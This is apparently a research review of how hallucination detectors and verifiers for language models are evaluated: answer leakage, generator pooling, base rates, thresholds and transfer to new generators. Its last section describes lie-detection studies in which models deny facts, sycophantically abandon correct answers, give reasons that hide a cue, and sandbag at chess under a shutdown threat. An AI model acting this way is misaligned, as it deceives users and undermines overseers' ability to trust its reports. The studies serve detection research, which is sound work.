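*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods, most of which read a language model's activations, on six test sets. In four of them (HaluEval, MedHallu, TruthfulQA and a collection of legal questions), the prompt contained both the correct answer and the false one. For the Tarn Bridge, the prompt would contain the question followed by "Correct: 1931" and "Hallucination: 1937". A probe can then learn to tell the two pieces of text apart, even if the model has no information about the bridge.

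To see how much the wording alone gives away, they calculated a score from word overlap:

s = cos(tfidf(false answer), tfidf(correct answer))

Here tfidf turns a text into a list of word counts weighted toward rare words, and cos measures how similar two lists are. The score uses no language model, yet it had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on the legal questions, 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. As printed, the formula gives one number per question, so it is unclear how it ranks individual answers.

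HaluEval's creators didn't intend this use. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, wanted to know whether language models can recognise false statements. They took 30,000 examples of quiz questions, dialogues and news summaries, and had ChatGPT write a false counterpart to each correct text. For a quiz question, it worked like this:

1. ChatGPT receives the question, the right answer and a passage with the relevant facts. It also gets examples of four kinds of mistake, such as contradicting the passage or misunderstanding the question.
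2. It writes a plausible wrong answer, with at most about five more words than the right one.
3. It writes another wrong answer after learning the same instructions piece by piece in a conversation.
4. It compares the two wrong answers and keeps the more plausible one.

In one example, "U.S. Highway 60" becomes "U.S. Highway 70". The original test shows a model only one randomly chosen answer from each pair, and ChatGPT judged 62.6% of the quiz answers correctly. The leak occurs when later researchers put both answers in one prompt.

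Even when answers are shown one at a time, they contain clues to whether they are hallucinated. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), a simple classifier using only six surface features of the text reached an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval's quiz answers and 0.821 on MedHallu. Word count was an obvious clue in HaluEval, probably because many right answers are only a word or two long, so even a few extra words stand out.

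Natural errors have a similar pattern. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, and that length alone often matched or beat far more complex detectors. Length is a legitimate clue because longer answers have more chances to contain an error, but a verifier that relies on it will flag long correct answers and can't locate errors. Its usefulness also depends on the task. Rathmayr and colleagues found that length alone had an AUROC of 0.712 on the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, but was close to chance on summaries (0.515) and business descriptions (0.482).

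Researchers can remove answer length as a clue by matching good and bad answers for length. After *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) did this for four models and two sets of questions, length alone scored between 0.500 and 0.530.

To control for leaked answers, Hussain and Kantarcioglu propose flagging any method whose AUROC is within 0.05 of the word-overlap score on the same test set. When they had the language model answer HaluEval's questions freely, with no answers in the prompt, the AUROC of their own probe, DRIFT, fell from 0.96 to 0.62.

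The flag is only a warning, because a method that checked the facts might also score 0.97 on HaluEval and get flagged, while one that exploited the leak less successfully and scored 0.87 would not. The paper also applies the rule inconsistently, since its main table does not flag DRIFT's 0.96. The second test is more informative, but the leak may not explain the whole drop, because the test replaced ChatGPT's planted errors with the model's own, which may be harder to detect.

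Some of the paper's other figures conflict. DRIFT scores 0.55 on MedHallu in one table and 0.89 in another, and the word-overlap score on HaluBench is given as both about 0.50 and 0.77. The near-chance results on *RAGTruth* discussed earlier come from the same experiments. The finding that HaluEval contains clues to its answers is better supported, because *Judging by the Cover* reached it by a different method.

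### Mixing generators with different error rates

A verifier can also score well by recognising which generator wrote an answer. Suppose generator A gets one answer in ten wrong and generator B gets six in ten wrong. A verifier that does not check facts but recognises B's style gives every answer from B a score of 0.6 and every answer from A a score of 0.2. All answers from the same generator get the same score, so the AUROC within each generator is 0.5.

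Now put all 20 answers into one test. It has 7 bad and 13 good answers, which make 91 pairs:

- In 54 pairs, the bad answer is from B and the good one is from A. The verifier ranks all of these correctly.
- In 4 pairs, the bad answer is from A and the good one is from B. It ranks all of these wrongly.
- In 33 pairs, both answers come from the same generator. These are ties, and each counts as half.

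The AUROC is (54 + 16.5) / 91, or 0.77, even though the verifier can't distinguish good answers from bad ones by the same generator.

Rathmayr and colleagues report both kinds of score for their combination of LettuceDetect and the Grounding Probe, each generator having 450 answers in the test:

| Generator | Answers with an error | LettuceDetect-large | Grounding Probe | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
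| GPT-4 | 9.3% | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.872 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.2% | 0.731 | 0.824 | 0.858 |
| Llama-2-70B | 38.0% | 0.873 | 0.865 | 0.904 |
| Llama-2-13B | 46.0% | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.934 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.2% | 0.820 | 0.842 | 0.875 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.8% | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.931 |
| Average of the six | | 0.826 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| All answers together | 34.9% | 0.864 | 0.894 | 0.924 |

Based on the error rates, only about 14% of the good–bad pairs in the pooled test come from a single generator. In the other 86%, the verifier can benefit from differences between generators. Mixing generators doesn't explain the entire gap between 0.896 and 0.924, because the plain average gives GPT-4's 42 faulty answers as much weight as Mistral's 251. Weighting each generator by its number of pairs gives an average of about 0.904.

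The separate scores for each generator are the relevant ones for a company that uses only one. Both verifiers were weakest on the two GPT models, which made the fewest errors and are probably the closest of the six to current commercial models. Those scores are also the least certain because they are based on so few faulty answers. For GPT-4, the 95% confidence interval for the combined score runs from 0.807 to 0.930.

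Pooling can also make one method look much better than another. LUMINA, which uses the generator's own activations, scored 0.857 in a test that evaluated GPT-4 and ChatGPT separately. The combined verifier averages 0.865 on the same two generators, a difference of 0.008, but its pooled score of 0.924 makes the difference look like 0.067. Rathmayr and colleagues claim no improvement over LUMINA.

### When errors are rare

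AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, but the share of flags that are right does. If π is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate (the share of good answers that the verifier wrongly flags), then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Lin and colleagues, whose HalluPeer dataset contains planted errors in peer reviews, also tested detectors on real reviews. Two experts compared 1,161 reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 machine learning conference with the papers they discussed. They found 20 errors without seeing any detector's output. The results are reported per review, with 20 faulty and 1,141 good, so the base rate of faulty reviews is 1.7%.

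The study's best detector was a 32-billion-parameter model trained only on planted errors in reviews for another conference. It flagged all 20 faulty reviews, but also 252 of the good ones (22.1%), so only about 7% of its 272 flags were correct.

A detector with the same training had a precision of 87% on planted errors in reviews for the same conference. About half the reviews in that test were faulty, and the scores imply a false-positive rate of about 13%. At that rate, precision on the real reviews would still have been only about 12%, so the change in base rate accounts for most of the drop in precision.

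Claude Opus 4.7, a general model prompted as a judge, caught 17 of the 20 faulty reviews with only three false alarms. The formula gives the precision each detector would have at other base rates, if its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same:

| Base rate | Trained detector | Claude Opus 4.7, prompted |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | over 99% |
| 10% | 33% | 97% |
| 1.7% | 7% | 85% |

At the real base rate, the trained detector gives about 13 false alarms for every real error, though both detectors might look usable on a test with equal numbers of good and bad reviews.

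Lin and colleagues present their detector as a first filter, since it leaves people with 272 reviews to read instead of 1,161. That is reasonable if missing an error would do serious harm. But a detector that catches 20 out of 20 errors could still have a true recall as low as about 83%. The test also doesn't show whether the detector flagged each of those reviews because of its error. Flagging 22.1% of reviews at random would have caught about four of the 20.

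In a separate check with a similar result, Lin and colleagues ran their detector on 13,803 real reviews and inspected 200 consecutive flags. Of these, 11 (5.5%) were genuine errors. In one, the reviewer wrote that a paper used the language model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2. Some false alarms arose because reviewers had repeated exaggerated claims from the papers.

Tools that detect faulty citations have the same problem. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of citations are faulty, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags are correct. The tools' ranking is the same at any base rate because it depends only on recall and the false-positive rate. A test can therefore identify the best tool without showing that it is good enough to use.

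*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) measures how far off a precision forecast can be when it ignores the base rate. One detector had precisions of 1.00 and 0.91 on collections with base rates of 100% and 82%. On the next collection, where the base rate was 10.5%, its precision was 0.183. Averaging the first two precisions would have predicted 0.955, while the formula above predicted 0.177.

### Choosing a threshold

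The best threshold for one base rate is usually wrong for another. Suppose a verifier's probabilities are accurate for the mixed *RAGTruth* test, where 34.9% of answers contain an error, and it gives an answer a score of 0.5. If the answer came from GPT-4, which made errors in only 9.3% of its answers, the score should be lower. Assuming that only the share of bad answers differs, and not what good and bad answers look like, the correction is

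new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

where π₁ is the old base rate and π₂ is the new one. A score of 0.5 means odds of 1, and the correction reduces them to about 0.19, or a probability of 16%. To flag only answers that are more likely bad than good, an operator would have to raise the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.84.

This helps explain the Grounding Probe's F1 of about 0.40 on the two GPT models. The combined verifier did better on those models, with F1 scores of 0.563 and 0.579, but still fell far below its pooled score of 0.820. A better threshold would recover only part of the loss, because rare errors are also harder to flag with high precision.

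Expected calibration error measures how well a verifier's probabilities match what happens. It sorts answers into groups by score, compares each group's average score with its share of bad answers, and averages the differences:

ECE = Σ_g (n_g / N) × |average score in g − share of bad answers in g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g and N is the total. If a group of 100 answers has an average score of 0.3 but only ten are bad, its difference is 0.2. On the whole *RAGTruth* test, the error was 0.101 for LettuceDetect-large, 0.073 for the best probe and 0.037 for the two combined. On individual tasks, the probe's error was as high as 0.121. Scores too high for one group of answers and too low for another can partly cancel out in the pooled figure.

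To measure a verifier's accuracy, an operator needs labelled answers from the system where it will be used. A few hundred give a fair estimate of the false-positive rate, because most of them are correct. Estimating recall takes far more, because 1,000 answers contain only about 20 errors if the error rate is 2%.

### Picking the winner on the test set

Test scores are partly luck, so the version of a verifier that scores highest tends to be a lucky one. Suppose 20 versions are each right 80% of the time, and each takes a separate test of 100 answers. The highest score will typically be about 87%. With 2,700 answers per test, it will be only a little over 81%. Versions usually take the same test, which makes their luck more similar and the effect smaller.

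Choosing the best configuration by its test set score can inflate reported accuracy, and Rathmayr and colleagues are unusually open about having done this. They scored about 944 configurations on the *RAGTruth* test set, and their headline result is the best of eight pairings of a text classifier with an observer. To estimate the inflation, they took 84 combinations of observer and weighting, chose the best on a random half of the test set, and scored it on the other half. Over 400 such splits, choosing the best combination inflated AUROC by an average of 0.002 and F1 by 0.007.

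These amounts are small compared with the effects of leaked answers or pooling, though the estimate covers only 84 of the 944 configurations. They matter mostly when two verifiers are nearly tied. For example, the combined verifier's F1 of 0.820 is 0.002 above the score reported for a newer version of LettuceDetect, and Rathmayr and colleagues describe the two scores as matching.

### A common test for sixteen detectors

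Results from different papers are hard to compare because each team chooses its own generators, prompts and labels. *OpenHalDet*, released in June 2026, runs 16 detectors under the same conditions. Its 17 datasets include quiz questions, summaries, mathematics, code and tool use. For all of them, as described earlier for *RAGTruth*, Li and colleagues generated new answers with four open models and labeled them with GPT-4o-mini. Using new answers also avoids the leak from HaluEval's pairs.

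Li and colleagues give every detector the same answers, and methods that compare several samples all use the same five samples. Cases where the generator gives no answer don't count. Each dataset has fixed portions for training, tuning and testing. They report AUROC and, for one generator, the time each detector takes to process 100 answers.

They group the detectors by the evidence they use. These are the average AUROCs for two of the generators:

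| Evidence from the generator | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, such as repeated answers or stated confidence | 0.661 | 0.606 |
| Word probabilities | 0.665 | 0.646 |
| Internal activations | 0.659 | 0.650 |

Methods that use activations did little or no better on average than methods that don't. Scores varied much more among methods of the same type. On Llama 3.2 3B, two methods that use activations, MIND and CCS, scored 0.755 and 0.567. Asking the model how confident it was scored 0.580, while comparing repeated answers scored 0.679 to 0.693. The best type of method also depended on the task. For the same generator, methods that use word probabilities did best on multilingual questions, and methods that use activations did best on science.

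Methods that need repeated answers were consistently the most expensive. The extra cost brought less benefit on ordinary questions than on reasoning and code.

*OpenHalDet* includes no separately trained text verifier such as LettuceDetect or MiniCheck, so it can't show how such verifiers compare with the detectors it tests. Its detectors that need training learn from the same dataset they are tested on, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would do on new material. All the labels come from one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the scores partly measure agreement with that model.

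### What a trustworthy evaluation reports

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) identifies two gaps in existing tests: few use long source documents, and none provides realistic labelling mistakes for measuring how well detectors cope with them. It also found that a basic prompted judge was competitive with specialised detectors, so a new verifier's score means little without that comparison. A careful report would include:

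- The number of good and bad answers, which generators wrote them, and whether the errors are natural or planted.
- Who or what labelled the answers, and by which criterion. Valjakka and colleagues found that automatic labels based on strict agreement with a reference wrongly mark many factually correct answers as hallucinated.
- Separate scores for each generator and task.
- The scores of a prompted judge, answer length and word overlap on the same test.
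- Counts of caught errors, missed errors and false alarms at a threshold chosen in advance, with the precision they imply at the base rate expected in use.
- How many versions the developers tried on the test set.

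## What happens when the generator is replaced

An operator who switches to a new generator but keeps the old verifier relies on scores measured on another model's answers. The new generator's answers can differ in wording, in how often they contain errors, and in how hard those errors are to notice.

Suppose the old generator tended to get the opening date wrong, writing "The Tarn Bridge opened in 1937." The new one may prefer longer sentences and get the date right nearly every time. When it makes a mistake, it may write that the bridge "closed for repairs in May 1974". All of those words appear in the source, but May is the month the bridge opened.

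A new generator usually changes the wording of outputs and makes errors both rarer and subtler. The new wording causes problems if the verifier has learned to recognise a generator's style instead of checking the facts. Rarer errors lower the share of flags that are correct, even if the verifier works as well as before, while subtler errors lower the share of errors it catches. Because these changes happen together, a lower score doesn't show which one caused it.

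### Leaving one generator out of training

The standard test keeps one generator's answers out of the training data and uses them only for testing. Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues ran an early version in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation* (2024). They ran each sentence through an evaluator, a language model that need not be the generator, and trained simple classifiers on four numbers taken from its word probabilities. They used 3,582 sentences that six language models had written to continue Wikipedia articles. To test on one model's sentences, they trained on those of the other five.

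A substitute evaluator often did as well as the generator itself, or better. On sentences by GPT-J, the much smaller GPT-2 scored 0.847 as evaluator and GPT-J scored 0.808, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. On sentences by OPT, however, OPT was the best evaluator. Quevedo and colleagues didn't train a comparison version that included the tested generator, so their results don't show how leaving it out affected performance.

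Rathmayr and colleagues trained the Grounding Probe, which classifies answers from an observer's activations, on all six *RAGTruth* generators, then trained further versions with one generator held out. Comparing the two kinds directly can mislead, so they added three controls.

Holding out a generator removes about a sixth of the training data, so a probe may do worse simply because it has fewer examples. One control for this is to train both versions of the probe on the same number of answers.

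Another problem is that all six generators answered the same 2,514 training prompts. If Llama-2-13B is held out, the probe has still been trained on five other models' answers to the same questions from the same passages, and it may have learned which passages tend to cause errors. In real use, a new generator will mostly get new questions. The second control splits the data by prompt, so no test prompt appears in training.

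To keep the training sets the same size, the version that includes the tested generator's answers must drop some answers from the other five generators. The third control keeps the tested generator in the training data and measures only the effect of dropping those other answers, which was about 0.001.

The table gives the change in AUROC when a generator is held out. A positive number means that the probe did better without it.

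| Control | Average change | Range across generators |
|---|---|---|
| Equal training size | +0.002 to +0.004, depending on the observer | −0.012 to +0.027 |
| No shared prompts | −0.003 | −0.018 to +0.013 |
| Effect of dropped answers subtracted | +0.001 | −0.011 to +0.013 |

The averages are too close to zero to show whether holding out a generator lowers AUROC. Any loss is probably no more than about 0.02, because the results vary by about that much from one generator to another. A loss of that size would be small, similar to the 0.015 gap between the largest and smallest observers.

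The limit applies to a fairly easy kind of replacement. All six generators date from 2023, and the same annotation rules applied to all of them. Three are Llama-2 models and two are GPT models, so for every generator except Mistral, at least one close relative stayed in the training data. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a switch from a 2023 model to one from 2026. It also covers only the probe, not its combination with LettuceDetect.

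### Scoring other models' answers

Obeso and colleagues, whose probes look for invented names and dates without a source, tested newer generators. They trained a probe with adapters on each of five open models, using that model's own long answers. Each probe then scored answers from all five models. The AUROC on the other models' answers was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUROC on answers from the model the probe was trained on.

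This test is harder than it looks because the answers come from an unfamiliar generator and the activations are no longer those that produced the text. A loss of 0.04 from both changes together is small. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also did about equally well, within 0.02, whether it was trained on that model's answers or on those of Llama-3.1-8B. An operator who changes generators may therefore be able to keep most of the old labelled data.

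Every probe did worse on answers from larger models than from smaller ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models correctly state facts that smaller models don't know, so the smaller models can't recognise them as correct. This should be less of a problem for a verifier with a source document, because the document supplies the facts. Probes built on larger models did better on all the answers, though they also had more adjustable parameters.

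Other detectors have transferred badly. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) compares two detectors of faulty reasoning steps, a "teacher" and a "student", each trained on the output of a single language model. The teacher's AUROC stayed between 0.901 and 0.917 on every model's output. The student also did well on the model it was trained on, but its AUROC on other models ranged from 0.334 to 0.585, where guessing would score 0.5. Testing only on the original generator would not have revealed this weakness.

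### Changing the model that plants the errors

Lin and colleagues tested whether their detector for peer reviews had merely learned the habits of Qwen3-32B, the model that planted its training errors. They had Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B plant errors in the same way, following the same list of error types, and ran the detector on the results without retraining it. For detecting errors, these were the F1 scores:

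| Test reviews and unit | Errors by Qwen3 | By Mistral | By Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, whole reviews | 89.8 | 87.8 | 91.7 |
| NeurIPS, sentences | 91.1 | 90.1 | 92.5 |
| ICLR, whole reviews | 89.1 | 87.9 | 89.2 |
| ICLR, sentences | 93.6 | 93.1 | 94.2 |

Replacing the generator shifted the detector's scores by only 1 to 2 points on average, and the scores rose with Llama's errors. Recall changed more than F1. On whole ICLR reviews, the detector caught 88.3% of Qwen's errors and 83.9% of Mistral's.

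The detector's scores for naming the type of error were less stable, with changes ranging from a loss of 5.9 points to a gain of 6.6, though Lin and colleagues describe them as generally within 5 points. When the detector had to mark the faulty words, its score for individual tokens changed by at most 2 points, and its score for exact spans fell by up to 4.5.

These results are good evidence that the detector doesn't depend on Qwen's choice of words. They are weaker evidence about replacing a generator, because the new models altered only selected sentences in reviews written by people. The instructions also fixed the types of error. The experiment therefore changed the wording of the errors but not their frequency, and their subtlety stayed largely the same.

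### Checks written as code

A verifier made of ordinary code might seem safe from changes in style. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had language models write small sets of Python functions that accept or reject an answer. A search program repeatedly picked a promising set, showed a language model some of the set's mistakes, and asked for improved versions. The final sets had one to six functions, which checked things like an answer's format or whether its parts were consistent.

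They developed the checks on labelled answers by GPT-4.1 and then applied them, unchanged, to answers by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table shows the F1 of the checks written by the two strongest models:

| Task | GPT-5.4's checks, on GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4's checks, on Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks, on GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks, on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 80.1 | 74.8 | 62.5 | 77.3 |
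| Programming | 79.6 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 58.8 |
| Calling software functions | 85.1 | 49.7 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| Following instructions | 42.6 | 37.1 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

Most of these checks carried over well, but both sets for function calls lost more than 20 points. GPT-5.4's set did no better on the Gemini answers than the first draft it wrote before the search. A set written by GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse than its first draft (46.1 against 49.7).

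The value 49.7 appears several times in the function-call results, which suggests a problem with the test. The reported scores are consistent with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. A set of checks that gives every answer the same verdict scores 49.7 if that verdict is correct for about 99% of the answers. The Gemini answers to this task were therefore probably almost all right or almost all wrong, with too few of the other kind to measure transfer properly.

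One of the reported gains may be illusory for a similar reason. On the instruction task, the score of GPT-5.4 mini's checks on Gemini answers rose from 22.4 to 41.5 during the search. If about 29% of the answers were right, accepting every answer would score 22.4 and rejecting every answer would score 41.5. The matching scores on GPT-4.1's answers fit the same explanation. Checks that reject every answer transfer perfectly to a new generator, but they are useless because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

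### Rarer errors from familiar generators

A verifier can do worse on one generator than on another even if it has trained on both. The per-generator results of Rathmayr and colleagues can be reduced to two groups by averaging the AUROCs in each:

| | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 (three sizes) and Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | about 10% | 38% to 56% |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.749 | 0.865 |
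| Grounding Probe | 0.818 | 0.877 |
| Both combined | 0.865 | 0.911 |

The probe's AUROC is 0.059 lower on the GPT models, and LettuceDetect's is 0.116 lower. Both gaps are several times the estimated drop from leaving a generator out of training. Unfamiliarity with the GPT models can't explain them, since both verifiers were trained on answers from all six models.

AUROC doesn't depend on how common errors are, so the GPT models' mistakes may have been harder to recognise. The training data may also be a cause, because it contains few GPT errors. The estimate is also uncertain, since the GPT models gave only 88 faulty answers in the test.

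By a rough calculation, the GPT models' lower error rate would explain most, but not all, of the probe's fall in F1 from 0.763 on all answers to about 0.40 on each of those models. If the probe catches 80% of the errors in the whole test, an F1 of 0.763 means that it also flags about 16% of the good answers. With the same two rates but errors in only 10% of answers, F1 would be about 0.50.

### Stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch

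The clearest measurements of how subtle errors are come from prompted judges on problems with a known answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had each of 15 language models judge solutions written by all 15 to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer.

Judges recognised correct solutions slightly more often when a stronger model had written them, but they caught a much smaller share of its mistakes. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern in all three subjects.

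Zhou and colleagues measured the catch rate on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts, in case stronger generators had failed only on harder problems. They also found that a problem's difficulty had no consistent effect on how often judges caught wrong solutions. Hard problems mainly led judges to reject correct solutions, often because a judge had solved the problem incorrectly itself.

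The difference seems to come from the kinds of errors the generators make. Weaker models contradict themselves or make other surface errors. A stronger model may overlook one case early on and then reason correctly from there, so the rest of the solution looks sound. When another language model checked the solutions for surface errors, it found them less often as the generators got stronger.

In a hypothetical example, an operator's old generator gets 40 answers in 100 wrong and the new one gets 15 wrong. The verifier catches these errors at the two rates above and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers.

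| Per 100 answers | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 40 | 15 |
| Wrong answers caught | 27 | 3 |
| Wrong answers that reach the user | 13 | 12 |
| All flags, including false alarms | 30 | 7 |

The new generator makes far fewer mistakes, but almost as many reach the user as before. The number of flags falls by about three quarters, and an operator could easily wrongly assume that the number of mistakes reaching users has fallen by a similar amount.

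A stronger judge is only a partial remedy. In mathematics, GPT-4o caught more errors than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, but its advantage shrank as the generators improved. Filtering with GPT-4o helped weak and medium generators most. On one group of problems, this filtering cut the accuracy gap between the 9-billion-parameter and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 from 10.3 points to 2.5.

### A trained verifier on newer proofs

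Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, tested both trained and prompted verifiers. They collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of 2025. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps in these solutions.

One of the trained verifiers was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Models were tested on finding the first wrong step, and their score was the harmonic mean of their accuracy on faulty and on correct solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on an older test with solutions by weaker generators, but 37.3 on the new test. GPT-5, prompted as a judge, scored 69.7 on the new test.

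The problems were also harder, and most asked for a proof instead of a single answer, so that fall can't be attributed to the newer generators alone. The mathematicians rejected steps that lacked a proper justification, while process reward models learn to predict whether a step can lead to the right final answer. A verifier trained to do that may accept a promising but unproved step.

Comparing the three generators on the same set of olympiad problems removes much of this difficulty. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also served as judges, and all three found Claude Sonnet 4's errors the easiest to catch. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the weakest generator, with only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. But a stronger generator's errors weren't always harder to catch. GPT-5 produced the most fully correct solutions, yet both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had more trouble catching Gemini's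 errors than GPT-5's.

The weaker verifiers failed by accepting almost every step, right or wrong. This failure is hard to notice in use because a verifier that misses nearly every error raises no more alarms than one checking a nearly perfect generator.

All of this concerns reasoning problems, where a judge may have to solve the problem to find the mistake. A verifier for document-based answers is given the evidence, so its recall may fall less. AUROCs on the GPT models in *RAGTruth* are also lower, but the differences are much smaller.

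### Errors that generator and verifier share

Similarity between the generator and the verifier can matter as well as strength. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tests this with questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after adjusting for how readily each model accepted answers in general and how convincing each model's mistakes were.

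Many trained verifiers start from an open language model such as Llama or Qwen. If an operator switches to a generator from the same family as the verifier, the two may share some gaps in knowledge. This is only a possibility, because the medical experiment tested identical models, not different models from one family. Shared gaps could also affect the figures for Qwen2.5-72B above, since the errors it caught least often came from a generator in its own family.

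*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes the problem mathematically. Let α be the chance that a verifier accepts a particular wrong answer. Its value differs from one error to another. If the same verifier checks an answer k times with random sampling, the share of wrong answers that pass every check is the average of αᵏ over the generator's errors:

share that passes = E[αᵏ]

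If α is 0.2 for every error, one check lets through 20% of the wrong answers, and three independent checks let through 0.8%. If the verifier instead always catches the same 80% of errors and always misses the other 20%, then 20% get through no matter how many checks are run.

A test that reports only the average catch rate can't distinguish the two cases. Which one applies depends on the errors the generator makes, and a new generator may make more of the kind the verifier never catches. The paper therefore argues for measuring α on the generator's own errors rather than on planted errors or another model's errors. By this standard, the old generator's test set can't establish how well the verifier works on the new generator.

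### What independence from the generator means

Rathmayr and colleagues argue that their probe is independent of the generator by design, because the generator affects it only through the finished text. The same is true of LettuceDetect, MiniCheck and every other verifier that reads only the source, the question and the answer.

But a new generator's wording and mistakes also appear in the text, so independent inputs don't guarantee unchanged accuracy. The held-out tests and the results of Obeso and colleagues suggest that a well-trained verifier loses little accuracy when the new generator is about as strong as the old one. If the new generator is much stronger, recall will probably fall. How much it would fall on document-based answers is uncertain, because the largest measured drops come from mathematics and mostly from prompted judges.

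An operator can measure how replacing the generator affects the verifier's accuracy by running both generators on the same questions and having people label a sample of each one's answers. The sample has to include answers that the verifier passed, because labelling only the flagged ones shows how many alarms are false but not how many errors the verifier missed. The operator can also use the labelled answers to set a new threshold or retrain the verifier, as long as some are kept aside for testing.

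## What happens when the kind of error changes

A verifier that works on a new generator's outputs can still fail on a new task. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (2026) tests both changes with a detector called GURI. The researchers trained GURI on one open model's answers and applied it, without retraining, to another model's answers from the same dataset. In 17 of 18 such tests, it beat a simple score based on the second model's confidence. When both the model and the dataset changed, GURI no longer beat that score on average.

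A new generator often makes the same kinds of mistakes as earlier ones, in the same kinds of text, but a new task can change what counts as a mistake. A statement that the source doesn't support is an error in a summary, whereas a bug fix is supposed to add code that isn't in the source, and that code is correct if it does what the user asked.

### Training models to detect their own lies

A lie is a different kind of error from a hallucination, because the model says something false that it apparently knows to be false. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models. They used 12 settings designed to make models lie, including these kinds:

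- Factual lies. A model acting as someone's representative denies a fact that it states correctly when asked neutrally.
- Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. The prompt threatens a chess model with shutdown if its rating passes 1200, and the model passes over a winning move that it otherwise finds.
- Unfaithful reasoning. Earlier examples teach the model that a star marks the right answer. It then chooses a wrong answer with a star and gives a reason that doesn't mention the star.
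- Sycophancy. The model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user.
- Roleplay. A model playing a drug company's media officer blames a recall on faulty packaging, although its instructions mention possible contamination.

To decide whether an answer was a lie, the researchers first asked the question neutrally and took the answer as the model's belief. They then asked again under pressure, looked for a contradiction, and checked whether the model stood by its answer when challenged. Finally, GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case.

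GPT-5's review changed about 25% of the labels, many of them for sycophancy. Mentioning the user's opinion sometimes changed an answer at random, but every shift towards that opinion had originally been labelled a lie. The new labels are also uncertain. One person checked about ten examples of each kind and agreed with GPT-5 on all the sycophancy examples, but on only seven in ten for unfaithful reasoning and six in ten for games.

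Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to detect the lies, some of which those models had told. Each detector read a conversation that ended with a question such as "Did you lie?" and answered yes or no, without writing any reasoning. The researchers trained each detector on about 5,000 examples, half of them lies. To test transfer, they trained on half of the lie types and tested on the other half.

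AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the error types included in training. It reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other error types, barely better than prompting the model without training, and longer training didn't close the gap between the two groups.

Larger models often did better with a prompt alone. Qwen3-235B reached 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. The comparison is inexact because Qwen was apparently judging its own lies, which may have been easier to recognise than Gemma's. The researchers also fine-tuned larger models, but the results were inconclusive because the scores were already so high.

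How well detectors transferred depended heavily on which types of lie they were trained and tested on. Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms. Training on factual lies didn't help with roleplay. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised sandbagging, but training on false claims of inability in a task with ASCII characters (plain keyboard symbols) worked well for sandbagging in chess.

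Hopkins and colleagues conclude that detectors learned the surface features of each setting instead of a general idea of deceit. The chess result supports this only weakly, because both settings involve hiding an ability, so the detector may have learned something real about that kind of lie. The chess prompts also print the board in ASCII characters, which alone could have helped the detector. The failure to transfer from factual lies to roleplay is better evidence, since the model contradicts a known fact in both.

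### Why the lie detectors may have failed

Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a model may have no access to the cause of its answer. In the star example, the star may determine the choice, while the model's explanation comes from the content of the question. If the model can't detect the star's influence, the omission isn't deliberate, and training can't teach the model to report it. Consistent with this, prompted models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves. A separate verifier wouldn't need self-knowledge, because it could see the star in the conversation. This account fits sandbagging less well, since the prompt openly states the reason to underperform.

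Some of the lies may also be reflexes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without intending to mislead anyone. Similarly, an unsure model may agree with a user because of how the question is worded. A detector trained on such cases could learn to recognise agreement and then fail to detect planned lies.

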